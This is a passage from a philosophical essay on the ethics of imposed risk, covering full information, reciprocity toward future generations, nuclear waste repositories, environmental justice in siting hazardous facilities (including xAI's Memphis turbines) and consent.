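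The risky medicine gives each child an expected utility of 0.825, so ex ante Pareto favours it. It also gives the children equal prospects. But suppose Teresa cares enough about the worse-off child that, if she knew which child would get 1 and which 0.65, she would choose the safe medicine, which gives both 0.8. She then knows that she would choose the safe medicine whether she learned that Adam or Bill would be lucky. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it now. They call the underlying rule the Principle of Full Information: if you know that you would rightly rank two options the same way whatever you learned, you should already rank them that way.

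Teresa might reply that each child's guardian would ask for the risky medicine. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that the guardians would ask for it only because they don't know what will happen. If Teresa knew that the medicine would harm Bill's interests, she couldn't justify giving it by pointing out that his guardian was still hopeful. In the actual case, she doesn't know which child will lose, but she knows that one guardian would object if fully informed. Mongin (2017) argues more generally that unanimous preferences have no normative standing unless people also have the same reasons for them.

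This argument is compatible with the view that equal chances matter. If a fair chance makes a bad result less unfair, Teresa has to compare 0.8 for both children with an unequal result in which the worse-off child had an equal chance of full sight. She might prefer the unequal result, and full information wouldn't change her mind. But the argument does rule out treating good and equal prospects as sufficient without considering what will happen to whoever loses.

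It is also less clear how far the argument applies to imposed risks. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve point out that their stylised cases don't involve imposing harm. If Adam and Bill were adults who wanted the gamble, Teresa could still refuse without violating their autonomy, because the medicine is hers. But on Hansson's view, people who live near a factory have a prima facie right not to be exposed to its risks, so their willingness to accept a gamble should carry more weight than Adam's and Bill's.

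Equal chances also depend on how we pick people out. Before the treatment, Adam has an even chance of full sight, but "the child who will do worse" has none, and Adam may be that child. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that, because of this problem, the ex ante Pareto principle is incompletely defined. On a lenient reading, it is enough that a policy improves everyone's prospects under one way of picking people out, and the principle is then equivalent to a version of utilitarianism. The paper defends a stricter reading, under which the policy must improve everyone's prospects however we pick people out. The risky medicine fails this stricter test because it gives the child who will do worse 0.65 instead of 0.8.

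None of this counts against option C, in which a hundred people live or die together, because we can't identify anyone whose risk is greater than 1 per cent. The Principle of Full Information doesn't settle the choice between C and A either, because Teresa would prefer C if she learned that nobody would die and A if she learned that everybody would. Fleurbaey thinks that when people are certain to share the same fate, society should follow their common expected utility, as if a single person were taking the risk.

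He proposes a criterion that does this and still counts unequal outcomes as worse. For each possible outcome, we find the level of wellbeing that would be just as good if everyone had it, then average these levels, weighted by probability. Suppose life counts as 1 and death as 0, and we again use the square root to express how much we dislike inequality. If *k* of the hundred people die, the average of the square roots is (100 − *k*)/100, and squaring that average gives the equal level. Option A scores 0.99², or 0.9801, and option B scores about 0.9802. Option C, the common catastrophe, scores highest at 0.99 because it is the only option that never leaves some people dead and others alive.

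Fleurbaey suspects that people who find this conclusion hard to accept are thinking of later generations, who might never exist if a catastrophe occurred. His framework includes everyone relevant, future people too if necessary. If C would also prevent the births of thousands of descendants, the calculation would have to include what they stand to lose as well as what the hundred stand to lose.

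## Risks to people who cannot reciprocate

Fleurbaey can include later generations in his calculation by adding up what they stand to lose. Theories based on reciprocity have more trouble including them, because nobody born in the year 3000 can expose anyone alive today to a risk. Some people alive now are in a similar position. A baby in a pram poses no danger to Karin's car, some severely disabled people will never endanger anyone, and a fishing village on a low island may lose its land to emissions from countries it can barely affect.

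Strict reciprocity can give two opposite answers about people who cannot reciprocate, and both are wrong. If a risk is permissible only when the exposed person imposes a comparable one, Karin may not drive past a baby however careful she is, and since there are babies in every town, she would hardly be allowed to drive at all. But if reciprocity is a bargain among people who can help or endanger one another, and only the parties have claims under it, the baby has no complaint even if Karin speeds past.

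Babies are the easiest case for fairness-based theories because they grow up. Gentile and Sacconi (2026), in *Justice Across Generations*, describe a debate about whether to judge fairness over whole lives or at each stage of life. Over a whole life, most people whom drivers put at risk as babies will later drive and put other babies at risk. This reasoning doesn't cover a child who dies at two, someone whose permanent disability prevents them from reciprocating, or people who will live long after us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* notes that people whose lives never overlap can't cooperate or exchange anything.

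### Being repaid by someone else

Indirect reciprocity means "I help you and somebody else helps me" (Nowak and Sigmund 2005, *Evolution of indirect reciprocity*). The biologists Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring*, used the idea to explain how natural selection could favour helping a stranger one will never meet again. In their model, people gain a good reputation by helping and lose it by refusing, and others help those with good reputations. Selection favours helping in this model only if the chance of knowing someone's reputation is greater than the cost of helping divided by the benefit to the person helped. If helping costs 1 and is worth 4 to the recipient, people must know each other's reputations more than a quarter of the time.

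The model explains why people behave as they do, but not why they ought to. In the model, people lose nothing by refusing to help if nobody finds out, but that doesn't make a secret refusal right. The model would also be a poor guide to morality, because its members help those with a reputation for helping others, which a person who can't help anyone would never earn.

Giving within families is closer to the pattern that matters between generations. Arrondel and Masson (2002), in *Altruism, Exchange or Indirect Reciprocity*, report evidence that what parents give their children depends partly on what the grandparents gave. The evidence, which is again about behaviour, comes mostly from France and the United States.

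In *Reciprocity* (1986), the American philosopher Lawrence Becker argues that people have a duty to have the virtue of reciprocity. He describes this virtue as a settled disposition to return good for good in proportion to what one has received, to resist evil without doing evil in return, and to make reparation for the harm one does. If the original giver is dead or out of reach, a fitting return can go to somebody else, as when a former student returns her teacher's help by teaching others. The duty to make reparation is especially relevant to people who cannot reciprocate, because it doesn't depend on what the victim has given anyone. On Becker's view, a driver who hit a baby's pram would owe the baby's family something.

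In *Three models of intergenerational reciprocity*, Axel Gosseries (2009) distinguishes descending, ascending and double reciprocity as models of what generations might owe each other. In the descending model, each generation repays the one before it by giving to the one after it. The ascending model fits pensions, where today's workers support the old and expect tomorrow's workers to support them in their own old age. In the double model, two generations repay each other directly, for example when parents pay for their children's schooling and the children later pay for their parents' pensions.

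Long-lasting risks can be passed only to later generations, so the descending model suits them best. Gosseries (2008), in *Theories of intergenerational justice*, divides this model into two maxims. The first is that a generation owes something to the next because it received something from the previous one. The second is that the duty is to pass on at least as much capital as the generation inherited, where capital includes technology, institutions, culture and the environment as well as money.

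### A chain of risks and benefits

Gosseries writes about capital, but we can extend his maxims to risk by subtracting inherited dangers from inherited benefits. Suppose that Karin's generation inherits knowledge and protection, such as vaccines and sea walls, worth 10. It also inherits dangers from its elders' technology, such as old mines and polluted soil, that reduce this balance to 7. It then owes the next generation a balance of at least 7. It may add new dangers that reduce the balance by 2 if it also adds new knowledge or protection worth at least 2, but it may not enjoy the benefits of a new technology and leave only the dangers behind.

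This avoids a problem that Hansson's condition has with future people. Large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children. If a country had never built nuclear reactors, probably none of the people living there in the year 3000 would have been born, and others would have lived instead. A woman living near the country's old waste can't say that she would have been better off without the reactors, because without them she wouldn't exist. This is called the non-identity problem and is associated with Derek Parfit. It makes it hard to judge whether a practice works to her advantage, as Hansson's condition requires. The chain only requires comparing what a generation received with what it passed on, which we can do without knowing who would otherwise have lived.

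But because the chain concerns totals, a generation could leave one very dangerous site as long as it also left enough good hospitals. As with the filters on the chemical plants, we must also ask whether people could have removed the danger cheaply.

### Where nuclear waste breaks the chain

The risks of radioactive waste can last up to a million years, according to Kermisch and Depaus (2023). The review *Intergenerational Ethical Issues and Communication Related to High-Level Nuclear Waste Repositories* uses a span of 100,000 years, based on experts' assessments of how long the waste stays toxic. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so about 6 per cent of it would be left after 100,000 years. That span is 4,000 generations of 25 years each.

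In an example with invented numbers, the first generation gets electricity worth 20 from its reactors. It spends some of the proceeds on research and hospitals, which are worth 6 to its children, and this inherited benefit halves with each later generation. The waste imposes a constant expected loss of 1.

| Generation | Benefit from the reactors | Risk from the waste | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
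| 1 | +20 | −1 | +19 |
| 2 | +6 | −1 | +5 |
| 3 | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| 4 | +1.5 | −1 | +0.5 |
| 5 | +0.75 | −1 | −0.25 |

From the fifth generation on, the reactors have done people more harm than good. A defender of nuclear power could argue that the benefits fade more slowly than this, or don't fade at all. Cheap electricity might pay for medical discoveries that people use for centuries, and reactors that replace coal leave later generations a less damaged climate.

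That is plausible for the next few centuries, but much less so for 4,000 generations. The plutonium will remain whatever anyone does, while knowledge and hospitals survive only if each generation passes them on. If each generation had a 99.9 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all 4,000 would succeed is about 2 per cent (0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰). This is too pessimistic as a forecast, because people can rediscover lost knowledge, but it shows how much the outcome depends on every generation. Gosseries's maxim about content also makes failures permanent. If one generation squanders half its inheritance, the next receives half as much and owes only half as much to its successors.

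The record so far isn't encouraging. Noema's *What America Owes The Nuclear Future*, by an anthropologist who worked in the US Department of Energy's Office of Nuclear Energy, describes American nuclear waste spread across storage sites near communities that never agreed to keep it indefinitely. The author sees the planned repository at Yucca Mountain as a sign of a political order that can't keep its commitments for even a few decades.

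Engineers have a good way to deal with the unreliability of later generations, which is to design nuclear waste disposal that does not depend on them. Kermisch (2023) explains in *Nuclear waste, retrievability and future generations* that deep geological disposal is passively safe, meaning that nobody has to do anything to keep it safe over the long term. A spokesman for the company that manages Finland's nuclear waste told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that its Onkalo repository will leave no sign above ground and that nobody would know it was there.

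Burying nuclear waste at Onkalo probably protects later people better than thousands of generations of guards could. But it is not an exchange, because people living above the site in 50,000 years may get nothing from the reactors and won't know about the waste. If the risk to them is acceptable, that is because the people who buried the waste made the risk very small, which looks like fulfilling an ordinary duty not to harm strangers.

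The chain also gives little guidance on how much the present generation should do. Taebi and Kloosterman (2007) compare using nuclear fuel once with reprocessing it. Reprocessing makes better use of uranium and leaves fewer long-term radiological risks, but it involves separating plutonium, which makes people less safe now. To choose between them, we need to know how much danger today's workers and neighbours should accept to protect people far in the future. The generation that invented reactors inherited no reactor waste, so it can't use what it received as a standard.

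One alternative is to give everyone the same protection regardless of when they live. *Ethical Theory Versus Unethical Practice* argues that the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Commission on Radiological Protection profess equitable protection for all generations but support practices that discriminate against later ones. *Ontario's proposed nuclear waste repository poses millennia-long ethical questions* describes a similar complaint about a Canadian project whose near-term benefits include jobs and local investment. Most of the people who bear the long-term risk will not be the ones who get those jobs, so the jobs can't compensate them for it.

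### Benefits that nobody asked for

Even where the chain holds, it is unclear why receiving a benefit should create a duty to a third party. In *Do Countries Have Moral Obligations?*, the political philosopher Brian Barry described reciprocity as the idea that people should return benefits and exchange equal value for equal value, and he considered it the least disputable conception of justice. But he doubted that an unrequested gift could bind anyone to give to others. If a stranger offers you a toffee apple and you enjoy it, you don't acquire a duty to hand out toffee apples. The benefits people inherit from earlier generations, such as penicillin, are also unrequested.

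Gosseries suggests that the wrong is free-riding. Someone who takes from earlier generations and leaves nothing is like a railway passenger who travels without a ticket at the expense of those who paid. The comparison fits someone who neglects a sea wall, which each generation has to maintain. It fits less well when people built something for their own use and it happened to outlast them. Becker thinks that even an unrequested benefit calls for a fitting return, though thanks would presumably be enough for a small one.

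Barry's objection is more serious when the return is exposure to a risk. Suppose Nils leaves a cake on Maja's doorstep every week, and she eats it. She may owe him some gratitude, but the cakes don't entitle him to store solvent next to her house. Similarly, future people's use of our libraries doesn't show that they owe it to us to accept our waste. Descending reciprocity can explain why a generation must pass on benefits, but a further argument is needed to show that those benefits permit it to impose risks.

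It is also unclear why people should owe the debt to the next generation when the previous one provided the benefit. Gosseries objects that if the debt is to the dead, a government would be basing its policies on the disputed view that the dead still exist in some morally relevant sense. *The Ethics of Intergenerational Relationships* discusses the work of the philosopher Matthias Fritsch, who holds that people can never repay such a gift with an equivalent and can only pass it on. That explains why the duty is to later generations, but only to someone who already accepts that there is a debt.

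The first and last generations in the chain also raise problems. The first received nothing, so the descending model gives it no reason to leave anything behind. Gosseries adds that each generation might count as the first with respect to whatever it invents. If so, the people who build a new technology owe their successors nothing for it, though new technologies are where successors most need protection. Comparing everything a generation inherits with everything it leaves avoids this problem for all but the very first generation. The last generation loses nothing in a descending chain, where it has nobody to repay, but in an ascending chain it pays for its elders' pensions and nobody pays for its own.

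### People who contribute nothing

In a 1990 article, the American philosopher Allen Buchanan contrasted justice as reciprocity with "subject-centred" justice, which bases people's claims on their own features, such as needs and capacities. He objected that if only contributors have claims of justice, people who can't contribute have none, however badly others treat them. These are often the people who most need protection.

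Who can contribute also depends on how a society organises its work. Schmidtz (2012), in *The Limits of Reciprocity*, quotes Buchanan's worry that a reciprocity theory can't be used to assess whether the choice of how to organise it is just. If most jobs in Maja's town require a car, her poor eyesight may keep her from working, but if the town has trams, she can contribute as much as anyone. She could reasonably complain about a decision to close the trams, but on a strict reciprocity theory, her complaint no longer counts once the decision has stopped her from contributing.

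Gosseries tests the idea that justice is based on reciprocity by considering a person with multiple congenital disabilities. Most people believe that justice requires society to care for her, but not because she gave them something, and they don't measure what she is owed by what she will give back. If so, reciprocity doesn't fully capture what people think about justice, even among contemporaries.

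Schmidtz puts reciprocity at the core of a just society, but he replies that any single principle is only one element of justice, so Buchanan's objection shows that reciprocity is incomplete, not that it is false. *Justice as Fairness and Reciprocity* gives reciprocity a more specific role. It holds that egalitarian duties to share are meant to create a relationship in which people recognise each other as equals, not to repay earlier benefits, and that these duties depend on a reasonable assurance that those who *are able* to reciprocate will do so. Someone who refuses to do his part may lose some of his claim to a share, but this doesn't apply to a baby or a severely disabled woman, because neither has refused.

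The philosopher Christie Hartley, whose argument Gentile and Sacconi summarise, tries to extend reciprocity to future people. She argues that citizens of a liberal democracy owe one another a commitment to a community of free and equal people, which they expect later generations to continue. They also know that later generations will be as inviolable as they are, meaning that nobody may sacrifice them for the general good. Citizens who ruined later people's living conditions would therefore betray their commitment to one another. But if the last two citizens who held this commitment released each other from it, they would still be wrong to poison later generations' water. Future people's inviolability seems to be a good enough reason to protect them, without any promise among the living.

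It seems better to decide whom we must protect by their moral status, and to use reciprocity only to divide the burdens of protecting them. The baby's right not to be exposed to risk then depends on what she is, not on whether she can benefit or harm Karin. Reciprocity can help decide how drivers and other taxpayers should share the cost of safer crossings. For nuclear waste, the moral status of future people requires a safe repository, and reciprocity supports charging its cost to the people who used the electricity.

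This leaves the question of how much risk we may impose on people who can't reciprocate, since a right against every risk would bring back the paralysis problem. Hansson's condition can answer it for many of them, because it makes extra provision for disability and doesn't require the exposed person to contribute. A baby or a disabled woman who will never drive can still gain from traffic, as Maja does. Nobody can show any such gain for the people above Onkalo. The most we can do for them is keep the risk at least as low as we would demand for people alive now who got nothing in return. That requires judging how small a risk is small enough, and we can't derive that judgment from reciprocity.

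## Where hazardous facilities are sited

Waste has to go somewhere, so its risks also fall unequally on people alive today. Been (1993) points out in *What's Fairness Got to Do with It?* that landfills, incinerators and similar facilities usually benefit society as a whole, while their burdens and risks fall on a small group of neighbours. People who protest against such a facility often agree that somebody should host it.

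Environmental justice is a movement, and now also a field of research, built on the claim that poor people and people of colour bear more than their fair share of such risks. The dispute is mostly about the word "equitable" in Hansson's condition. A landfill can benefit a whole state, perhaps even its own neighbours, and still be part of an unfair system if the same kind of neighbourhood hosts every landfill.

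### Warren County and the studies that followed

In 1978, someone illegally dumped PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, along 241 miles of road in North Carolina. The state decided to bury the contaminated soil and evaluated more than 90 locations, looking for clay soil above the water table and few people nearby. It considered the final two sites essentially equivalent. One belonged to Chatham County, which refused to sell it, and the state had no power to take the land. The state put the landfill at the other site, in Warren County. Protests there in 1982 led to more than 500 arrests.

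Two members of Congress then asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, to look at who lived near such landfills in eight southeastern states. GAO's *Siting of Hazardous Waste Landfills* (1983) covers the four landfills the agency found that were not attached to an industrial plant, using figures from the 1980 census.

| Landfill | Residents of the host area | Black residents | Black residents, whole state | In poverty | In poverty, whole state |
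|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Waste Management, Alabama | 626 | 90% | 26% | 42% | 19% |
| SCA Services, South Carolina | 849 | 38% | 30% | 31% | 16% |
| Industrial Chemical Company, South Carolina | 728 | 52% | 30% | 26% | 16% |
| Warren County, North Carolina | 804 | 66% | 22% | 32% | 14% |

The study is small, covering four host areas with about 3,000 people in total. GAO did not examine why these sites were chosen, who lived there at the time, or whether the landfills endangered residents.

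The United Church of Christ's *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States* (1987) extended the question to the whole country by comparing zip code areas with and without commercial hazardous waste facilities. On average, minorities made up 12 per cent of the population in areas without a facility, 24 per cent in areas with one, and 38 per cent in areas with several or with one of the five largest landfills. Race predicted the facilities' locations better than income did, even after the study allowed for region and urbanisation.

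The church also reported that three out of five Black and Hispanic Americans lived in communities with abandoned or closed toxic waste sites. The disparity was small, since more than half of all Americans also lived in such communities. Been's *Locally Undesirable Land Uses in Minority Neighborhoods* gives the study's figures as 57 per cent of African Americans and Latinos and 54 per cent of whites.

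Comparing zip codes or census tracts (small areas that the census uses) is an imprecise way to measure who lives near a hazardous waste facility. Some tracts with a facility cover less than a tenth of a square mile and others cover thousands of square miles, and about half of the facilities are within a quarter of a mile of a tract boundary. A family across the street from an incinerator may therefore count as living in an area without one. Distance-based methods instead draw a circle around each facility. If a quarter of a tract's area is inside the circle, they count a quarter of its residents as living near the facility.

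*Toxic Wastes and Race at Twenty* (Bullard, Mohai and colleagues, 2007) reports that more than nine million people lived within 3 kilometres of one of 413 commercial hazardous waste facilities. People of colour made up 56 per cent of these residents, compared with 30 per cent of people living elsewhere, and 69 per cent where several facilities were close together. Poverty rates were 18 per cent near the facilities and 12 per cent elsewhere. We can't tell from these figures whether the disparity had grown since 1987, because both the method and the population had changed. Distance from a facility is also only a rough guide to how much danger people are in.

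The pattern does not hold for every kind of waste. GAO's *Hazardous and Nonhazardous Waste* (1995) reported that fewer than half of the ordinary municipal landfills in a national sample had a higher share of minority or low-income residents within a mile than in the rest of the county. But comparing each landfill with its own county would miss any tendency to put landfills in poorer counties.

Percentages can also obscure how many people a choice affects. Been imagines a town of 5,000 people, 12 per cent of them people of colour, and a town of 1,000, 20 per cent of them people of colour. By the usual measure, putting a landfill in the smaller town is the discriminatory choice, but it exposes 200 people of colour rather than 600. Under a theory that considers each exposed person, it matters what each of those 200 gets in return, which neither the percentage nor the head count measures.

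### Whether the people or the facility came first

Most of these studies describe who lives near a facility now. Vicki Been argued that they therefore can't rule out the possibility that the neighbourhood changed after the facility was built. A new landfill makes a neighbourhood less pleasant, so people who can afford to leave do so, and falling prices attract people who can't afford to live elsewhere. Housing discrimination then steers people of colour to the same streets, whatever their income. Even if officials had chosen the sites fairly, poor people and people of colour would eventually "come to the nuisance".

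She tested this using older censuses. At the four landfills in the 1983 study, the share of Black residents was already 1.6 to 3.3 times the state average around the time of siting. It then fell at all four, by about a third at two of them, whereas her explanation predicts a rise. She also re-examined part of a study of Houston's landfills and incinerators by the sociologist Robert Bullard. The host neighbourhoods in Houston were somewhat poorer and had more Black residents than others from the start, and both differences grew after the facilities opened. Both samples were too small to settle the question.

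Whether a family arrived before or after a facility was built matters for fairness. Suppose a landfill lowers the price of every nearby house by $20,000. A family that already owned one has lost $20,000 and now bears a risk. A family that moves in ten years later pays $20,000 less in return for accepting the risk, so it may have no complaint. But this holds only if the second family could have lived somewhere else. If landlords and banks kept it out of other neighbourhoods, as landlords did with Maja, the discount doesn't show that the exchange was fair.

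Whether the facilities or the residents came first also affects the remedy. If the housing market produces the pattern, spreading new facilities evenly would help only until people moved again, and enforcing the laws against housing discrimination might do more.

Later national studies gave confusing results. *Which came first, people or pollution?* (Mohai and Saha, 2015) reviews two from the 1990s that found little sign either of biased siting or of poor people moving in afterwards. Both compared whole census tracts. Mohai and Saha's companion study instead used 3-kilometre circles around 319 hazardous waste facilities that opened between 1966 and 1995. In every five-year period, companies had sited them in places with a smaller share of white residents than elsewhere. The white share then fell further, but where earlier censuses allowed a comparison, it had usually been falling before the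 facility arrived. When Mohai and Saha analysed the same facilities by whole tracts, the disparities mostly disappeared, so the use of whole tracts probably explains much of the earlier confusion.

They conclude that racial discrimination and a search for the "path of least resistance" best explain the pattern. The evidence is stronger on when the facilities arrived than on why. Once they controlled for property values, education and occupation, neither the Black nor the Hispanic share of residents predicted siting in the expected direction in 1971–75. In 1991–95, only the Asian and Pacific Islander share did. The racial pattern was clearest between 1976 and 1985. Researchers also still disagree about how much people's later moves add to the pattern. Depro, Timmins and O'Neil (2012), in *Meeting Urban Housing Needs*, attribute the mixed evidence to the traditional models used to study it.

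Some planners openly recommended siting facilities where residents were least likely to resist. Been quotes a 1984 consultants' report to the California Waste Management Board. The report noted that richer and better-educated people organise more effectively, and advised keeping incinerators at least five miles from middle- and upper-class neighbourhoods. Such advice fails Hansson's condition whether or not race is a factor, because showing that Ms. Smith is unlikely to resist a risk does not show that exposing her to it is acceptable.

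### Four rules for choosing a site

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a county of 100,000 people needs a hazardous waste incinerator and three towns have suitable sites. The incinerator gives each county resident a benefit of 0.2 and imposes an expected loss of 1 on each person who lives near it.

| Town | People near the site | Total expected loss | Smallest payment they would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
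| Alder (poor) | 1,100 | 1,100 | $1.1 million |
| Birch (middle-income) | 1,000 | 1,000 | $3 million |
| Cedar (rich) | 1,200 | 1,200 | $12 million |

If the county minimises total harm, it chooses Birch. The county gains 20,000 and loses 1,000, but each neighbour in Birch gains 0.2 and loses 1, so the incinerator does not work to their advantage. The risk isn't reciprocal either, because the other towns impose it on them and bear nothing similar. When the county later needs a landfill, the same calculation will probably select Birch again, which is one way that facilities come to cluster. Still, some version of this rule has to come first, since nobody would want an incinerator next to a hospital for the sake of equality. North Carolina applied criteria of this kind for soil, groundwater and population, and they left Warren and Chatham counties roughly tied. The state could then have chosen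 between them on grounds of fairness without making anyone less safe, but it chose Warren, which couldn't refuse.

A lottery would have been a suitable way to break that tie. Among the three invented towns, it raises the average loss from 1,000 to 1,100, a modest increase in return for equal chances. But each neighbour would have a one-in-three chance of losing 1, an expected loss of 0.33, in return for a benefit of 0.2, so the lottery fails the test of advantage even ex ante. With twenty similar sites, the expected loss falls to 0.05 and everyone's prospects improve, though the people near the chosen site still end up 0.8 worse off.

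Lotteries work better for a series of facilities. If the county excludes towns that have already hosted a facility from later draws, Birch may get the incinerator, Cedar the landfill and Alder the sewage works. Each town then bears a risk for the others, which is close to actual reciprocity. New York City pursued the same aim without a lottery in 1990, when it adopted criteria meant to ensure that every borough, and every community within it, takes its fair share of undesirable facilities.

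The county can satisfy the requirement of advantage directly by paying the neighbours more than their net loss of 0.8, and Hansson's condition allows money to take the place of a comparable risk. But if the county looks for the lowest price, it will choose Alder. The incinerator would harm Alder's residents as much as it would harm anyone else. They ask for less because they are poor and need the money more. The United Church of Christ worried about such offers for this reason, and thought that communities with high unemployment were particularly vulnerable to them.

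Forbidding the bargain would leave Alder without the incinerator but also without the money, so a ban is hard to defend on Alder's behalf. Changing the price would be fairer. The county could base the payment on what the incinerator is worth to the county, or pay any host what Cedar would have asked. Alder might still volunteer, but it would get a reasonable share of the gain instead of the least it would accept.

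### When money lowers acceptance

Offering payment may also make people less willing to accept a facility. In *The Cost of Price Incentives*, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee (1997) report a survey of 305 residents of a Swiss community that the authorities were considering as the site of a nuclear waste repository. Asked whether they would accept the repository, 50.8 per cent said yes. When the interviewers repeated the question with an offer of yearly compensation, ranging from about $2,200 to $6,500 per person, acceptance fell to 24.6 per cent. They then made a higher offer to everyone who refused, and only one person changed their mind.

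Frey and Oberholzer-Gee's explanation is that many residents had been willing to host the repository as a civic duty, and that the offer of payment weakened that motive. They found little evidence that people took the money as a sign of greater danger. This was a survey, in which answers committed no one to anything, so people might behave differently in a real negotiation. Still, it suggests that many people will accept a risk if they think it is their turn. A county that wants to pay its hosts might therefore do better to choose the site by a fair procedure first and discuss money afterwards.

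A local veto lets the neighbours decide for themselves whether they are better off. But all three towns may refuse, and then the waste stays where it is. In North Carolina, it stayed beside the road. Another weakness is that some places have a veto and others don't. Chatham County could refuse because it happened to own the land. If Cedar and Birch can refuse and Alder can't, the incinerator just goes to Alder.

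Canada combined several of these rules to find a site for its used nuclear fuel. In 2010, the Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which the country's nuclear power producers fund, invited communities to volunteer, and 22 did. It screened them for safety, offered them money and let them withdraw. In November 2024, it chose a site in northwestern Ontario after the township of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation both agreed to go ahead.

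This is much better than what happened in Warren County, but it still exposes some people who never agreed, and the fairness of a veto depends on who holds it. In South Bruce, the other finalist, only about 51 per cent of voters supported hosting the repository, so nearly half would have had it against their will. Another First Nation, Eagle Lake, went to court over the choice of the northwestern site because the organisation had not treated it as a host whose consent was required.

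### American law after 2025

Residents who think their neighbourhood has more than its share of hazards have few ways to challenge this in American courts. Been explains that suits under the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause failed because plaintiffs had to prove that officials intended to discriminate. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2001, private plaintiffs have faced the same requirement under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. A site-selection process that always chooses the same neighbourhoods is therefore usually lawful unless someone can show that race was the reason.

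President Clinton's Executive Order 12898, issued in 1994, was meant to fill part of this gap. It directed federal agencies to identify and address disproportionate environmental harm to minority and low-income populations, but gave nobody a right to sue. Bullard and colleagues complained in 2007 that the Environmental Protection Agency had failed to implement the order, and urged Congress to write it into law. Because it was only an executive order, a later president could revoke it, and President Trump did so on 21 January 2025. In April 2025, he told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unintentional discrimination.

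Pollution laws and state laws still apply. New Jersey, for example, requires regulators to consider the burdens a community already bears before they permit certain new facilities there. Elsewhere, neighbours can usually still argue that a plant breaks emissions rules, but it is much harder for them to oppose a lawful plant on the grounds that the area already has too many.

### Data centres and their power plants

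These arguments also apply to AI data centres with their own gas turbines, which emit nitrogen oxides that contribute to smog. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI opened a very large data centre in southwest Memphis, near the historically Black neighbourhood of Boxtown, and powered it partly with gas turbines. Memphis already had a long history of such burdens. In the 1987 study, it had 173 uncontrolled toxic waste sites, the most of any city listed.

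In June 2025, the civil rights organisation NAACP gave notice that it intended to sue xAI for running turbines without the permits required by the Clean Air Act. The company had treated the turbines as temporary and exempt. The county health department permitted 15 turbines the following month. In February 2026, the NAACP gave notice of a similar suit over turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI was generating power for its expansion.

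Both disputes are about permits, but a permit would not make the exposure fair. People in Boxtown impose no comparable risk on xAI or its customers, so the risk is nonreciprocal. Some residents may use xAI's chatbot, but they could use it just as well if the turbines were elsewhere. To show that the data centre works to residents' advantage, xAI or the city would have to point to local benefits, such as jobs or tax revenue spent in nearby neighbourhoods. They would also have to explain why residents should bear any pollution that better controls or a different power supply could have prevented at moderate cost.

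All four siting rules could help with data centres, because a company can train a model far from the people who will use it. It could look for a place with few neighbours, pay the neighbours it has, or go elsewhere if they refuse. A region that expects many data centres could have its communities take turns hosting them.

### Risks that no location escapes

None of these rules works the same way for a catastrophe that spreads everywhere. Suppose someone uses an AI model to make a virus, and it infects a tenth of the people in every country. The virus kills 1 per cent of those infected in a country with good hospitals and 3 per cent in a country with few hospitals, so a resident's risk of death is one in 1,000 in the first country and three in 1,000 in the second. Moving the developer's offices or data centres would not change these risks, so choosing the least harmful site would not reduce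 them and a lottery between sites would not redistribute them. A veto would give each country the power to stop the project altogether, which is much greater than a town's power to send an incinerator to the next town.

The idea of a fair share still applies, but to the means of coping rather than to the location. The second country has a claim to hospitals, vaccines and early warning, because it faces three times the risk from something it may have had no part in building. Money could help if it arrived early enough to pay for these protections. In a catastrophe that killed everyone, though, better hospitals would make no difference, and people in both countries would face the same risk.

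## Whether those exposed must have a say

Suppose Nils fits good filters to his solvent plant and pays the neighbours a fair share of its profits. Maja, one of the neighbours, no longer has a complaint about what she gets. But Nils alone decides how much solvent to make, which filters are good enough and how much to pay, and he could change any of this tomorrow. Someone might think the arrangement is still unfair because he has this much control.

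In *The Ethics of Risk*, Hansson requires that a practice be fair and advantageous, and also that each person have as much influence over her exposure as everyone similarly exposed can have without losing the social benefits that justify the risk. Under this rule, Nils owes each neighbour a vote on the filters, since they could all have one without anyone losing solvent or medicine. He doesn't owe them individual vetoes, which would probably close the plant and end the exchange that justified the risk.

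### Consent outside the clinic

Doctors ask for informed consent to protect their patients' autonomy. Asveld (2006) explains in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* that people have since proposed it as a way to legitimise technological risks. Hansson argues that informed consent does not apply to groups whom a company or a government must deal with collectively.

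Hansson objects to requiring informed consent for risks like those from Nils's plant, partly because a surgeon knows whose consent she needs, while Nils can't list everyone who will breathe his emissions. Requiring consent would also give each person a veto. Hansson's most important objection is that people are asked to consent only once a proposal is finished. By the time Nils asks his neighbours whether they accept the plant, he has already chosen the site, the process and the filters. They may have wanted a smaller plant or a different solvent, but they can only accept or refuse the plant he proposes. Hansson thinks informed consent may still suit a company's dealings with individual customers and employees.

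Residents could instead authorise a risk collectively, for example by referendum. But 700 people upwind of a plant could outvote 300 people downwind. Residents could also elect representatives, who would have time to study the filters and ask for other designs. But representatives answer to the people who elect them, which leaves out the next town, children and people not yet born. Or the law could let any exposed person contest the decision before an independent body with the power to stop the plant. This protects even a single objector, but she has to know about the risk and find the time and money to object. These arrangements work better together, since representatives can raise alternatives early and a right to contest helps people whom the majority has overlooked.

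### Three roles and seven questions

To find out who lacks influence in a particular case, Hansson sorts people by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it or decide about it. One person can have more than one of these roles. Hansson and a co-author paired the roles to produce seven questions, which they illustrated with railway examples.

- *The exposed and the beneficiaries:* How far do the exposed people benefit? Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair? Could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair?
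- *The exposed and the decision-makers:* How far do the exposed people decide about the risk? Do they have all the relevant information? Are there some whom nobody can inform or include?
- *The decision-makers and the beneficiaries:* Do the decision-makers benefit from other people's exposure?

At a level crossing without barriers, for instance, passengers benefit from fast trains, people who cross the track bear the risk, and the railway decides whether to build a barrier. If the railway would have to pay for the barrier, it also benefits from not building it.

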